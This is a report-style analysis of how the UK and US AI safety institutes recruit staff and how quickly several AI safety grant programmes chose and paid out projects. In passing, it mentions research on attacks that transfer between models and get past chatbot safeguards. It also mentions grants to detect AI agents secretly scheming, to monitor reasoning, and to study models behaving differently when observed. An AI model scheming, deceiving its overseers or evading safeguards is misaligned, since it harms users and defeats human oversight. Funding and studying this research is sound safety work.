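NIST has two main ways to pay more. It can create "senior-level" or "scientific and professional" posts for specialists ranked above GS-15 who don't manage large organisations, or it can use the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring system. The Institute for Progress thinks the US institute would need these routes to attract senior researchers and team leaders. The AI Security and Innovation Act would add a third route, for up to 15 experts.

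The institute can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend a professor to a federal agency for a limited time without the professor having to resign. Other agencies can send staff on "details", and the home agency keeps paying them if the detail is non-reimbursable. Both arrangements help an office with little money, but the staff eventually go back. The Institute for Progress calls them piecemeal and says they would not be enough even for its cheaper $26 million version of the institute.

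The think tank also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships at NIST. These fellowships might get around both the pay ceiling and the budget limit, but companies would then be helping to fund the agency that tests their products.

Being allowed to pay higher salaries is of limited use without a larger budget. The US institute's $10 million covers about 28 people on the top GS-15 salary, or about half as many if it doubled their pay.

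The UK institute had much more room in its budget. In November 2023 Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that its £100 million was for two financial years, 2023-24 and 2024-25 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The original announcement hadn't specified a period. Paying 50 technical staff an extra £100,000 each would have cost £5 million a year, before tax and pensions, out of a budget of £50 million a year. The institute could have afforded this, so the pay rules, rather than the budget, held salaries down.

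### Hiring without an open competition

British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. In 2024-25, departments used exceptions for 4,498 of their 60,544 appointments, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment.

A department can usually make these appointments itself for up to two years. But it needs the regulator's approval to appoint anyone at or above Pay Band 2, the grade for directors, or anyone in a lower grade who earns that much (Civil Service Commission, 2024). Offering an engineer a competitive salary could therefore require another approval.

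The institute took this problem to the regulator in 2024. It was competing for people who normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The regulator responded by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute fill a certain type of post without seeking approval for each person. In return, the institute had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on the people it hired. The regulator later expanded the pilot and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

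The institute used these approvals for at least 15 well-paid appointments that it reported between April and October 2025. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists them, including two software engineers and two research engineers. The list leaves out people who turned the job down and those whose names are confidential. Exceptions were also common further down the pay scale. DSIT said in its *Response* to a question about its hiring that many of its recent exceptional appointments were technical staff for the institute.

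All 15 appointments were for 24 months, so the institute will have to keep renewing or replacing staff. If 50 people in a technical team of 100 were on two-year terms, about 25 terms would end each year, and the institute would have to renew or replace about two people a month to stay the same size. For the best-paid staff, renewal also needs the regulator's approval.

### Security clearance

Security checks limit who can do certain jobs and when they can start. Every recruit to the AI Security Institute's red team must pass a basic check before appointment, and the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level, Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, according to the institute's *Careers* page. Developed Vetting, the most demanding level, usually requires ten years.

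A researcher who moves from San Francisco on a two-year contract might therefore qualify for a Security Check only as the contract ends. The institute avoids some of this difficulty by not requiring clearance for every post. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But a 2025 post on chemical and biological risks required Developed Vetting, which limited the job largely to UK nationals, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*.

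The institute's own selection process also takes time. Red-team applicants can face six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. These would be hard to fit into a week even without civil service rules. The regulator's account describes the one-week norm but not how long the institute actually takes to hire.

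### Pay, slow procedures or too few people?

The institute's leaders played down the pay problem at first. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reports that Hogarth said in 2023 that neither budget nor competition from large technology companies had been a barrier to attracting people. Mian told MPs that officials had worried about recruitment and were "pleasantly surprised" by the people who came. Both men had reason to sound confident, and the first recruits were probably the people most willing to accept lower pay. Jade Leung, for example, took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023, according to *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024).

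By 2026 pay had become a more obvious concern. The New York Times called recruitment a challenge. In the middle of the year the institute was looking for someone to improve pay and staff retention, at a salary of £44,620. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes pay and retention as top priorities for the director and chief technical officer. Researchers can accept a large pay cut more easily for two years than for ten, so low pay may harm retention more than recruitment.

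Slow procedures probably mattered most before the class approvals. Hogarth's May 2024 progress report for the AI Security Institute mentioned the "difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" but didn't describe them. Net growth in the technical team rose only from about two people a month that spring to about three afterwards, so faster approvals can't have sped up recruitment much. Procedures were probably a bigger obstacle in the United States, where the average federal hire takes 101 days, compared with the one-week norm.

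The claim that too few people are qualified is partly true. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told MPs in December 2023 that people "allege" the true experts would fit into one train carriage. A carriage typically seats fewer than 100 people, and the institute alone now has more than 100 technical staff. Much of the institute's work probably doesn't need those experts, though the claim may instead have been an exaggeration. At least six of the 15 appointments in 2025 drew on a wider job market: four in software engineering, one in information security and one in programme management.

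A shortage of candidates is a more convincing explanation for why it was hard to recruit research leaders and fill jobs that require both rare knowledge and high security clearance. In a 2024 advert for a *Recruitment Lead* to run the AI Safety Institute's headhunting, DSIT called AI research "the most competitive talent field in the world". By spring 2026 a specialist team was approaching researchers at AI companies and start-ups directly. In its advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, the institute asked for a manager who would rather leave a post empty than make a mediocre hire, so it may have left some vacancies open by choice.

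Figures on hiring and turnover would help separate the explanations. Few qualified applicants per post would suggest a shortage of candidates, and many refused offers would suggest that pay was too low. If candidates often dropped out while waiting, or took months to start, that would suggest that hiring procedures were too slow. High turnover after a year or two would suggest that people could accept the pay only temporarily, although short contracts would produce the same pattern.

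The evidence so far suggests that the pay ceiling best explains why the UK institute struggled to recruit senior staff, and that the special approvals removed much of the procedural delay. Neither pay nor procedure seems to have been the main problem at the US institute, which had money for only a few dozen people and then lost a series of directors. Recruitment can also stop because there are no vacancies. In November 2026, weeks after the Treasury promised the UK institute another £120 million, its careers page listed no open technical roles, though it may have been between recruitment rounds.

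### Do the institutes add researchers or move them?

Some of the institutes' recruits, including Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, already worked on AI safety, so hiring them didn't by itself enlarge the field. The UK institute "poached" well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Its technical staff also come from universities and nonprofits, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page.

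A moderate pay rise at the UK institute would probably hurt universities and poorly paid nonprofits most, because it would help the institute outbid other public-interest employers long before it could outbid OpenAI. The UK institute's lowest red-team salary is already 27% above the top of the Turing Institute's range for a research engineer, but even its highest can't compete with the packages at AI companies. Hiring from other public-interest employers could also hurt the UK institute itself. Mian told MPs that it relied on a few outside organisations, some of them small, for some of its technical expertise. Losing two people from a team of ten could seriously weaken one of these partners.

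Supporters of the institutes reply that the same researcher can do more good in government. Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister at the Bletchley Park summit, told MPs that companies can't adequately test for some national security risks because they don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. Irving argued on UK AISI's blog that technical work close to policy is even more understaffed than other safety work, especially at senior level. All but one of the many people he asked about his decision to move thought the institute was the better choice.

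Secret information is the strongest part of this case, because a company or nonprofit can't easily get it. But many foreign recruits can't get the clearance to see it for at least two years. Access to unreleased models is a weaker argument when recruiting from AI companies, where safety researchers may already have it and can also see how their employer trains its models. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive details of that training, although the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

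The institute's authority is also limited, since it advises ministers but can't regulate anyone. Irving was writing on his employer's blog. He accepted that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher worked close to policy. His argument supports moving some senior people into government, but it gets weaker as more of them move.

### How to count additions to the field

The number of people an institute hires is a gross figure. A rough estimate of the net gain is:

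net additions = recruits new to the field + newcomers who replace those who moved − people who would have joined the field anyway

Suppose an institute hires 30 researchers, 10 of them new to AI safety and 20 from other safety organisations. Those organisations fill 12 of their 20 vacancies with newcomers, so the field gains 22 people. If four of the 22 would have entered the field anyway, the net addition is 18. Hires from one safety organisation to another don't count, because they leave a vacancy at the organisation the person left.

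To make this calculation, the institutes would need to record what each recruit did before, including whether they already worked on safety. A researcher who previously built commercial models at Google DeepMind adds to the safety field, while one from its safety team doesn't. Previous employers would need to report whether they replaced the person, how long that took and where the replacement came from. Recruits could also say in surveys what they would have done without the job, although such answers aren't always reliable.

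The institutes would also need to know where people go when they leave. An engineer hired from outside the field on a two-year contract might later join a safety nonprofit and stay in the field, or return to commercial work and leave the field after only two years. Experience matters too, because if a nonprofit replaces a senior researcher with a new graduate, the total number of researchers stays the same, but the lost expertise may take years to recover.

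## How quickly did OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund pay out?

OpenAI awarded Fast Grants to 50 projects within nine months of launching the programme, and probably chose them much sooner. Four AI companies and several philanthropists had set up the AI Safety Fund with a similar sum two months before Fast Grants launched, and the fund still had money to award after 26 months. Neither programme seems to have published how much it has paid out, so only their awards can be compared.

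| | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 14 December 2023 | October 2023 |
| Headline figure | $10 million | More than $10 million |
| Manager | OpenAI | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Proposals | 2,700 | Over 100 in the second round |
| Awards | 50, total value unknown | 11 in the second round, worth over $5 million |
| Earliest sign of awards | July 2024 | April 2024 |
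| Money left to award | Unknown | Some, in December 2025 |

OpenAI and Eric Schmidt gave money to both funds, so the difference in speed probably has more to do with how the funds worked than with who paid for them.

### The terms of the Fast Grants

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million and a one-year fellowship for graduate students worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The grants ran for one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a listing by the University of Technology Sydney.

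OpenAI cut several of the steps that slow academic funding. It told applicants to keep the main application short, and it asked winners only for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end of the grant. It also hoped to pay students their computing money directly, so that the students, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

University procedures still took up some of the application period. UTS set an internal deadline of 9 February 2024, nine days before OpenAI's, because its grants team submitted all of the university's applications. That left its researchers 57 of the 66 days to apply.

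OpenAI was particularly interested in three research problems. The first was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might one day make an AI lie detector possible. The second was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. The third was weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of whether a weak supervisor can control a much stronger model, as people would have to do with superhuman AI.

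*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) gave grant applicants an example of research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The team trained large models on labels generated by smaller models, and the large models did better than the smaller ones. The team also published its code, so newcomers could start from a working experiment.

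It is unclear how much of the $10 million came from Schmidt. OpenAI called the programme a partnership with him but didn't give his share. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, says only that he provided "a portion". A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, but cited no evidence. If that is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

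### 2,700 applications for 50 grants

OpenAI published the terms, but the numbers of applications and awards come from universities that won grants. OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*. That is 1.9%, consistent with the "below 2%" acceptance rate in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). Both universities may have got their figures from OpenAI, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

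Even if every applicant had asked for only the $100,000 minimum, the requests would have totaled $270 million, 27 times the size of OpenAI's fund. OpenAI could probably have awarded more money just as quickly, although these figures don't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

OpenAI may not have awarded the full $10 million. It made fifty grants of at least $100,000 each, so the total was at least $5 million. If it awarded all the money, the average grant was $200,000. Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, received a grant of that size, but one grant is poor evidence of the average.

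OpenAI promised applicants a reply within four weeks, which meant answering everyone by 17 March 2024. Reading 2,700 proposals at half an hour each would take 1,350 hours, or more than eight people working full time for four weeks. A company of OpenAI's size could manage that, but it is a lot to ask of a research team with its own work. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the date it notified the winners, so it is hard to tell whether it met its deadline.

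Recipients' accounts show only the latest possible dates for the awards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published in July 2024, acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one contributor, so OpenAI had made at least one award within about seven months of the launch. The University of Virginia announced its grant on 18 September, according to Press-News.org's copy of the release, and Oxford announced its own on 13 November. Universities often publicise grants long after winning them, so these later dates don't show that OpenAI was slow.

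### What the grants paid for

Research can start long after a grant is awarded. In September 2024, six months after OpenAI's deadline for replying, the University of Virginia still expected Meng to begin his project "soon". If OpenAI replied on time, he had waited about twice as long as the programme took to go from launch to decisions. He may have been waiting for a contract, a student or the new academic year.

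He planned to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labelled data, which is close to the weak-to-strong problem. He also wanted to find out how training should change as human knowledge grows, and to compare training data from people with data from AI systems.

Oxford's grant pays for the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, who studies the internal reasoning of language models. His research plan was the core of the proposal, so his supervisors didn't have to recruit anyone after winning the money. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so a grant of one or two years would cover only part of it. Oxford didn't publish the amount.

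*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* is an early paper linked to the programme, but the grant probably contributed little to it. If OpenAI decided in mid-March, the paper was published at most four months after the contributor who received the grant was awarded it. Nine contributors acknowledge funding, from sources that include research councils, foundations and Google. The paper surveys unsolved technical problems in governing AI, which was not one of OpenAI's three main topics. The grant more likely supported the researcher's work in general, as grants to individuals often do.

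The longest grants lasted two years, so most of the 50 projects should have finished by late 2026. OpenAI expected all the grantees to publish. But it doesn't seem to have released a list of them, so the way to find out what the $10 million produced is to search for papers that acknowledge the grants.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over four years.

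OpenAI gave this figure without a timetable. It could mean that the team would have a fifth of those machines throughout the four years, or that it would receive a fifth of the total computing in instalments, perhaps mostly at the end. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the 48-month period. With equal instalments, the team would have been due only about a fifth of the promised computing by then.

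The team probably received much less computing power than it expected. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for processors and that its computing budget never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have released usage figures that would show the exact share. But Leike had run the team and was writing under his own name, so there is little reason to doubt that it was short of computing power.

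Virginia and Oxford announced their grants four and six months after the team closed, so the closure did not end all the grants. It probably reduced the help that came with them. OpenAI had promised winners a shared discussion group with its researchers and planned to hold office hours. Sutskever, Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI lists as contributors to the programme's launch, left the company in spring 2024.

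Some of the team's research continued inside OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a July 2024 paper on using language models to find mistakes in other models' work, thanks Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment". OpenAI staff had probably done much of the work before the two left, so the paper is limited evidence of the company's commitment afterwards. Critics saw the team's closure as part of a wider retreat from safety work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had also closed its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings.

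OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but there is no sign of a second round of Fast Grants. It announced its next fellowship for outside safety researchers more than two years later, on 6 April 2026, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants had until 3 May to apply and could wait until 25 July for an answer, almost three times as long as the four weeks OpenAI had promised in 2023. OpenAI has also given about £5.6 million to the UK-led Alignment Project, leaving the choice of projects to others, according to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

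### Two rounds of grants in 26 months

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the forum's founding members, gave part of the money. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, according to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024). The companies chose the Meridian Institute to hand out the grants. A committee of outside experts, company representatives and grant specialists would advise it, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*.

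The AI Safety Fund started awarding its first grants in April 2024, six months after its launch. It invited specific researchers who were developing ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of advanced models, which avoided the wait for an open call and the work of sorting applications. The fund planned to name the recipients in July, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, which does not give the number of grants or their total value.

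Researchers outside that group had to wait longer, because the fund didn't issue its first open calls until late 2024, more than a year after its launch. The calls closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as AI-generated images. On 11 December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named 11 recipients it had selected from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total.

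Recipients may have waited less than the 11 months between the deadline and this announcement. The forum wrote that they "have received" the money, so it had made the awards earlier. It had also published a post about grants for biological risks in June 2025, which suggests that some biosecurity projects got their money around then, five months after the deadline. Even that would be longer than OpenAI had planned to take from its launch to its final decision.

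The awards averaged over $450,000, more than OpenAI's. Apollo Research received money to detect scheming, where AI agents secretly pursue their own aims, using monitors that don't look inside the model. SecureBio is testing whether agents can do tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo and SecureBio already specialised in this kind of research, so the grants probably brought fewer newcomers into the field than OpenAI's did.

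The second round used roughly half of the original $10 million, and the first round used an unknown part of the rest. The forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research, but it has not said how much is left or when it will spend it.

### Did an outside manager and narrow topics slow the fund down?

The companies had a good reason to use an outside manager, because the fund paid for independent tests of models like theirs, and a company that chose its own testers could favour lenient ones. But Meridian needed procedures and an advisory committee that suited several donors, which probably explains some of the six months before the fund's first grants. OpenAI could use its own staff and make its own decisions.

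Using Meridian also made the fund depend on another organisation's survival. When Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, the second call had been over for five months and the fund hadn't yet named any of that round's winners. The forum hasn't blamed the change of manager for the delay, though moving contracts and payments could easily take months. The fund is also somewhat less independent now that the companies' own industry body runs it.

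Managing grants internally was also risky because the team in charge could close, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. OpenAI had planned to make its grant decisions two months before the team closed. If it kept to that timetable, the winners already had their awards when the people behind the programme left. The AI Safety Fund lost its manager in the middle of its largest known round, so its slower pace left more of its money exposed to the disruption.

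The AI Safety Fund's narrow topics should have made selection easier. The number of applications can't explain a wait of several months, since reading 100 proposals at half an hour each takes 50 hours. The fund may have needed longer to find reviewers who understood both AI and biological weapons, or to check that a project would not produce dangerous information. It also had to choose its topics and write separate calls for them, which may be one reason the open calls came so late. OpenAI issued a single call that listed a few preferred topics but accepted almost any research on making advanced AI safe.

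Another restriction probably saved time: the Frontier Model Forum allowed the AI Safety Fund to support only research on models that companies had already deployed. Researchers could usually get access to these models without negotiating with a developer, which had taken even the UK institute a long time. However, they could not use the money to look for faults in a model before its release.

The broad call was quick for OpenAI but took applicants a lot of time. If each of the 2,650 unsuccessful proposals took ten hours to write, researchers spent 26,500 hours on them, or about 15 years of full-time work. Narrower calls waste less time because fewer people apply. About one in ten applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round got a grant, compared with one in 54 at OpenAI.

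## How quickly did Schmidt Sciences' safety money reach researchers?

Schmidt Sciences named its first 27 AI safety projects 95 days after the proposal deadline, and the researchers probably began work in spring 2025 or later. It opened a second round a month after announcing these projects, and in 2026 it invited applications for much larger grants. In mid-September 2026, its programme page still listed no awards from that call.

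| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Draft research agenda |
| 8 November 2024 | Deadline for the first round |
| 11 February 2025 | Announcement of 27 projects and $10 million |
| 13 March 2025 | Launch of the second round |
| 30 April 2025 | Deadline for short applications to the second round |
| July to September 2025 | Expected start of second-round projects |
| 18 February 2026 | Launch of the Science of Trustworthy AI call |
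| 17 May 2026 | Deadline for that call |
| Summer 2026 | Promised decisions |

### Naming the winners and the sum together

Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), the draft agenda for the first round, asked for research on how to test large language models. Developers already used many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), but the funder thought few had a clear scientific basis. It wanted to know how well a test on one model predicts the behaviour of another, and how to detect whether a model saw the test questions during training.

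*Call for Proposals* (Jean-Charles, 2024) publicised the programme to computer scientists on 31 October, eight days before the deadline. The notice did not include the amount available. Schmidt Sciences may well have settled the budget privately, but it announced the $10 million only when it could name recipients.

OpenAI did the opposite with its Fast Grants, announcing the $10 million first and then asking for proposals. This makes the two programmes hard to compare, because the faster one depends on where the count starts:

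| Count starts at | Schmidt Sciences, first round | OpenAI Fast Grants, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the money | 0 days | 94 days |
| Deadline for proposals | Up to 95 days | 28 days |

Counting from the deadline is fairer because it measures how long the funder took to choose. By that measure, OpenAI planned to be more than three times as fast as Schmidt Sciences, although OpenAI may have missed its target and Schmidt Sciences may have told its winners before February.

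The same choice affects the share of money awarded. A funder that announces a sum together with its recipients has awarded all of it on the first day. The UK government announced £100 million before it had a chair for its taskforce, so every later delay was visible. But announcing a large sum early can attract applicants, as it did for OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have published how many people applied to its first round.

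The 27 grants averaged about $370,000. That is more than the Fast Grants, which averaged $200,000 if OpenAI awarded the full $10 million, and less than the grants in the AI Safety Fund's second round, which averaged $450,000 or more.

### When did the work begin?

Schmidt Sciences said in February 2025 that it had selected the projects. Some grant agreements may have come weeks or months later, because a university normally has to agree terms before a researcher can spend anything. Schmidt Sciences (2025) described the money as "already awarded" on 30 July, when it joined the UK-led Alignment Project, so the formal awards came at most 264 days after the deadline.

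Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have published start dates for the first round. On 5 March 2025, the University of Illinois still described its two professors' projects in the future tense, which suggests the work had barely started. This is weak evidence, since press offices often write about ongoing research that way.

### Computing and access to models

Besides money, grantees received time on high-performance computers from the Center for AI Safety and credits from OpenAI for its API, which lets a program send questions to a model and receive answers.

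With API credits, a researcher can test one of OpenAI's leading models thousands of times without paying for each answer, but can't see the model's weights or internal calculations. Studying those requires an open-weight model and computers to run it on. One first-round project looks inside models for signs that they have memorised test questions, so it probably needs computers more than API credits.

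Having computing time and credits from the start can save a university group months of applying for computer time. The $370,000 average doesn't include them, so it understates what each project received, though it is hard to say by how much without figures for both.

API access is much more limited than the access a company's own researchers have, and the company may change or withdraw a model halfway through an experiment. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences was looking for other model providers, and its 2026 call offered credits from several. The call also offered help from software engineers and a choice between money for computing and time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines.

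### Three projects from the first round

Zico Kolter is studying why attacks developed against one AI model often work on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Research he published in 2023 showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. If attacks transfer between models, someone can prepare them on a freely available model and then use them on a closed one. An explanation could help developers stop a whole class of attacks instead of blocking each one as it appears. Kolter also sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose models he studies.

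Daniel Kang's project measures whether AI agents can carry out complex cyber attacks, and Bo Li is building a virtual environment that automatically attacks AI systems to find their faults (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Li also wants to find out how much access to a model testers need for different kinds of evaluation. This bears directly on the UK institute's difficulties, because governments have less reason to press companies for more than API access if outside testers can find most faults that way. If they can't, an agreement that gives only API access is worth less than it seems.

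Both universities described plans, and neither they nor the funder's project list names a paper from these three grants. The time from award to paper therefore has to be estimated from the acknowledgements in the researchers' later work. As with the Fast Grants, these are an unreliable guide to what a grant paid for, especially because the first call told applicants to build on their existing work. Kang's benchmark could produce results sooner than Kolter's project, because a researcher can publish tests and first scores without explaining why models behave as they do.

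Kang's and Li's projects both seem to fall outside the draft agenda, which excluded research on models' cyber abilities and on automated red-teaming (using software to search for ways to make a model misbehave). A third project is titled "Formal Verification of Software", although the agenda left conventional formal verification (using mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification) to the British funder ARIA. That project may not conflict with the agenda, since Schmidt Sciences' doubts were about proving things about language models themselves. Schmidt Sciences had called the agenda a draft and expected to revise it. Evidently it either cared more about a proposal's quality than about following its list strictly, or changed the list before choosing projects.

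Most of the other recipients also work at universities. The programme's list, as copied by the grant search site Granted AI, includes researchers at Princeton, Stanford and ETH Zürich. It also includes David Krueger, who had helped set up the UK taskforce.

### A faster second round

Schmidt Sciences launched its next call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), 30 days after announcing the first recipients. The call offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months on reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which improve their answers by doing more computation before they reply. These models write out intermediate steps, and Schmidt Sciences particularly wanted to know whether those steps reveal how a model reached its answer.

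Applicants first sent up to 500 words, and Schmidt Sciences invited some of them to write a full proposal in May. This avoids much of the wasted effort of a broad call, because most unsuccessful applicants write one page instead of a full proposal. Schmidt Sciences expected work to start between July and September, three and a half to six and a half months after the launch.

It also acknowledged that "not all teams are positioned to jump right into this work". Applicants who reached the second stage could describe the staff and equipment they already had. Funding teams that are ready gets research done sooner, but it may add less to the field than a slower grant to a new group.

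Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists 20 projects from this round. At $500,000 each they would have cost $10 million, so the round was probably no larger than the first. One project is about whether monitoring a model's written reasoning will significantly improve safety. Another, judging by its title, is about whether reasoning models behave differently when someone is observing them. Projects that started on time should finish between July 2026 and March 2027, so many of their final results are probably still to come.

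The funder also capped indirect costs, which pay for university buildings and administration, at 10%. American universities often charge 50% or more on federal grants. If the percentage applies to direct costs, a $500,000 grant leaves about $455,000 for research at a 10% rate and $333,000 at 50%. Under the cap, the university has to cover the rest of its overheads from other income.

### Grants of up to $5 million and more

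Schmidt Sciences raised its maximum grant at least tenfold in the Science of Trustworthy AI call. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for one to three years, with proposals due by 17 May 2026. A $5 million grant would be about 13 times the average first-round grant.

The programme excluded new methods for making models safer in 2024 but asked for them in 2026. In 2026 it also sought research on overseeing AI systems that outperform their human supervisors. The Fast Grants, which Eric Schmidt helped to fund, had supported work on a similar problem two years earlier. The Schmidt Sciences research agenda describes most existing work on this kind of oversight as theoretical, but argues that models are now capable enough for useful experiments.

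Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in summer 2026. Its page listed no awards in September, but it may have met the deadline by telling applicants privately. It doesn't seem to have published the number of applicants or the total it plans to spend, so later awards can't be compared with an announced total.

Schmidt Sciences ran at least two other safety calls in 2026. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million and a deadline of 26 May. The second call offers $10 million for work on the risks of many AI agents interacting. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the partners include Google DeepMind and ARIA, and Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. The partners announced the money before choosing recipients, so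 this time outsiders can see how long the selection takes. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to decide in the autumn.

Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme is easy to confuse with its safety funding. AI2050 gives two-year fellowships for research on making AI beneficial to society, which covers far more than safety. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to $12 million to 25 fellows in December 2024, and Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) reported more than $18 million for the next 28. Some fellows may study safety, but adding both sums to the $10 million of February 2025 would make the first safety round look four times its size.

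### Could universities use the larger grants?

The funder's main argument for larger grants is that ambitious projects need a lot of computing, several kinds of expertise and time. Small grants can't easily pay for all three. A professor with $370,000 can support a couple of students for a while, but probably can't also hire engineers and run large experiments. Schmidt Sciences also thinks academics could contribute much more to research on the largest models, a field AI companies currently dominate.

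The number of proposals OpenAI turned down for its Fast Grants is some independent evidence of demand. But many people applying for small grants doesn't show that a few groups could spend $5 million well.

OpenAI allowed $150,000 a year for a graduate student, including computing. At that rate, $5 million would pay for 11 students for three years. Few professors could recruit and supervise that many additional students at once. A group could spend the money faster by hiring experienced engineers or buying computer time, though the engineers would be hard to recruit at university salaries.

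The terms of the call suggest that the funder saw this difficulty. It preferred proposals from several laboratories working together, which spreads the recruiting among them. For the larger grants, it gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus for the lead researcher, presumably because a well-known professor can win grants more easily than find time to supervise the work. It also set a higher standard for these grants and kept the smaller tier open.

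Schmidt Sciences chose the size of the grants before it saw the applications, so the $5 million figure is evidence of what it was willing to give. It also has an administrative reason to prefer large grants, since two take less work to manage than 27 smaller ones. The applications would be better evidence about universities, especially how many groups asked for over $1 million and how many of those the reviewers thought worth funding. Even good applications wouldn't show whether the groups could do the harder part, filling their new posts, which could take most of the first year of a three-year project.

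## What happened when the UK institute funded outside researchers?

The UK institute chose 80 outside projects from more than 1,100 applications to two of its three grant schemes. It probably announced the first 20 later than it had promised. It announced the other 60 projects three months after it had hoped to answer applicants. By August 2026 it no longer expected to repeat its largest scheme that year.

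| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Headline figure | £8.5 million | £5 million | £15 million, later £27 million |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Unknown | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Unknown | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | Unknown | 60 |
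| Promised timing | By January 2025 | Within 12 weeks of applying | 5 to 19 November 2025 |
| Awards announced | By 25 April 2025 | Unknown | 19 February 2026 |

### Why the institute gives grants

Grants let the institute pay people who wouldn't apply for its jobs. An economics professor at Yale is unlikely to give up a permanent post for a two-year civil service contract, but may well take on a project about AI. Most such work doesn't require a British security clearance, and the civil service pay ceiling doesn't apply.

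A grant fund can also take money from companies and charities. OpenAI can fairly easily help pay for a university project on AI safety, but it would look very odd if the company paid the salaries of the officials who test its models.

An institute that gives grants still has to hire people to write the call for proposals, check the applicants, judge the applications and follow the projects. In its two later schemes, the UK institute gave part of this work to its own researchers, so the number of projects it could handle depended on how many researchers it had.

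### Twenty Systemic Safety Grants

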